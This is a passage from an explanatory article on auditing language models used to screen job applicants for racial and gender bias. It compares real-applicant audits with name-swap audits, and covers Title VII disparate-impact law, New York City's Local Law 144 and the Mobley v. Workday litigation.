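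Auditors could compare applicants with similar qualifications and backgrounds, but employers' records, like labour surveys, rarely include everything that matters.

### Both methods on the same applications

Gaebler and colleagues used both methods on the 801 applications to the Texas school district. About 45% of the applicants were Black and 39% were White. The applicants had not reported their race, so a researcher judged it from the interview videos. A second person checked 50 of them and agreed on race in 90% of cases.

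Gaebler and colleagues first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. The direction of the racial gap depended on the rating an applicant needed to count as selected. With a cut-off of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The researchers warned that the estimates were imprecise.

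If the model selected a quarter of each group, the margin of error on the difference in selection rates between roughly 360 Black and 312 White applicants would be about 6.6 percentage points. The impact ratio could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.30, so even finding equal selection rates couldn't rule out a ratio below 0.8. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,600 applicants per group.

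Name swaps gave more precise results because every application appeared under names from every group, so differences in quality cancelled out. The researchers expected to be able to detect a difference of 0.1 points on the five-point scale. The slight preference they found for minority names changed selection rates by only a few percentage points, an effect that a comparison of the real applicants could easily have missed. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* that treating individual names as random effects left these results largely unchanged.

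Name-swap audits are more precise, but they address a narrower question. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little, so most of the gap among real applicants probably came from the rest of the application. A model given no names would pass a name-swap audit but could still select one group less often because of differences in qualifications, dialect or work history. The researchers could also still predict applicants' race from the redacted text, so redaction didn't guarantee that race had no influence.

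Gaebler and colleagues later repeated the comparison of real applicants with 11 models. Almost every model had a ratio of selection rates that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off, partly because some models graded more harshly than others. The same percentage-point gap gives a lower ratio when a model selects fewer people. For example, selection rates of 92% and 90% give a ratio of 0.98, while rates of 10% and 8% give 0.80. An employer could therefore pass or fail the test by moving the cut-off, without changing how the model scores anyone.

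### When race or class matters in law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on hiring discrimination, covers race, colour, sex, national origin and religion (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). It doesn't list social class, which American employment law generally doesn't protect.

Title VII allows two kinds of claim. For disparate treatment, an applicant must show that race was a reason for the decision. For disparate impact, the applicant must show that a practice that doesn't mention race excludes one group much more often than another. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact.

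Whether a model responds to race or class matters most in a disparate treatment claim. If it marks applicants down because it infers that they are Black, race is a reason for the decision. Race is probably still a reason if the model infers from their race that they are poor and marks them down for poverty. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't use women's longer average lifespan to justify charging them more for their pensions. By the same logic, a generalisation about Black applicants' backgrounds wouldn't excuse treating an individual worse because of race.

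A model's response to the class that a name suggests is harder to categorize. Suppose a model marks down DaQuan but not Jabari, and also marks down White applicants whose names suggest the same level of poverty as DaQuan. An employer could argue that the model was responding to class, which Title VII doesn't cover. Some philosophers regard class as part of race and would reject that distinction, but the argument could still weaken a disparate treatment claim. An audit with names matched on perceived class would help test the employer's argument. Courts also haven't settled what counts as a language model's "reason".

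The applicant could instead claim disparate impact. If names that suggest poverty are more common among Black applicants, a model that marks down those names could lower Black applicants' selection rate even if it ignores race. The applicant wouldn't have to prove that race influenced the model, and the employer would struggle to show that guessing family background from a first name is necessary for the business. But a name-swap audit that uses a few distinctive names can't establish how large the effect is among real applicants, most of whom have other names.

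Passing the four-fifths test doesn't rule out disparate treatment. The largest racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues was Llama-3.1-8B's three-point preference for Black-coded names, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93 for White-coded names. That ratio passes the test, but rejecting an individual applicant because of race could still be unlawful. Title VII protects White applicants too, so a preference for Black-coded names raises the same issue.

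### What New York City requires auditors to compute

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit when employers use certain automated tools to assess job candidates. An independent auditor has to calculate impact ratios by race and gender, and the employer must publish the results. Here is an invented example for race:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
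|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 80 | 36 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76, which is below four-fifths. The difference from White applicants is only just statistically significant, and with half as many applicants in each group it wouldn't be. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

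The law doesn't require a name-swap test or an explanation of the gap, and a low ratio alone doesn't oblige the employer to change anything. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. But employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and Gaebler and colleagues cite research that found only 19 published audits in the first six months.

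An audit can also comply with the law while hiding adverse impact in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine a vendor's data from several employers. When pymetrics' data were pooled this way, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.90.

### Federal policy and the Workday case

The federal government is reducing its enforcement of disparate impact law. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In October 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In that guidance, the EEOC had warned that rejecting everyone with a record could disproportionately exclude Black and Hispanic applicants.

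The four-fifths rule may also lose its official status. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the rule. The EEOC also voted in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers give the race and sex of their workers. Auditors need applicant records to calculate impact ratios whether or not those reports continue, because the reports cover only employees.

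None of this removes disparate impact from Title VII, which Congress amended to include it in 1991, and applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the software company's recommendation tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he is suing Workday as an agent of the employers that use its software. The court allowed the case to proceed in July 2024, and in May 2025 it let other applicants join the age claim, though not the race claim. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also face nationwide age discrimination claims under California law.

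The plaintiffs now want to bring race, sex, age and disability claims on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that employers made the decisions, that most people in the age group have no evidence that its tools scored them, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone. It is due to hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.
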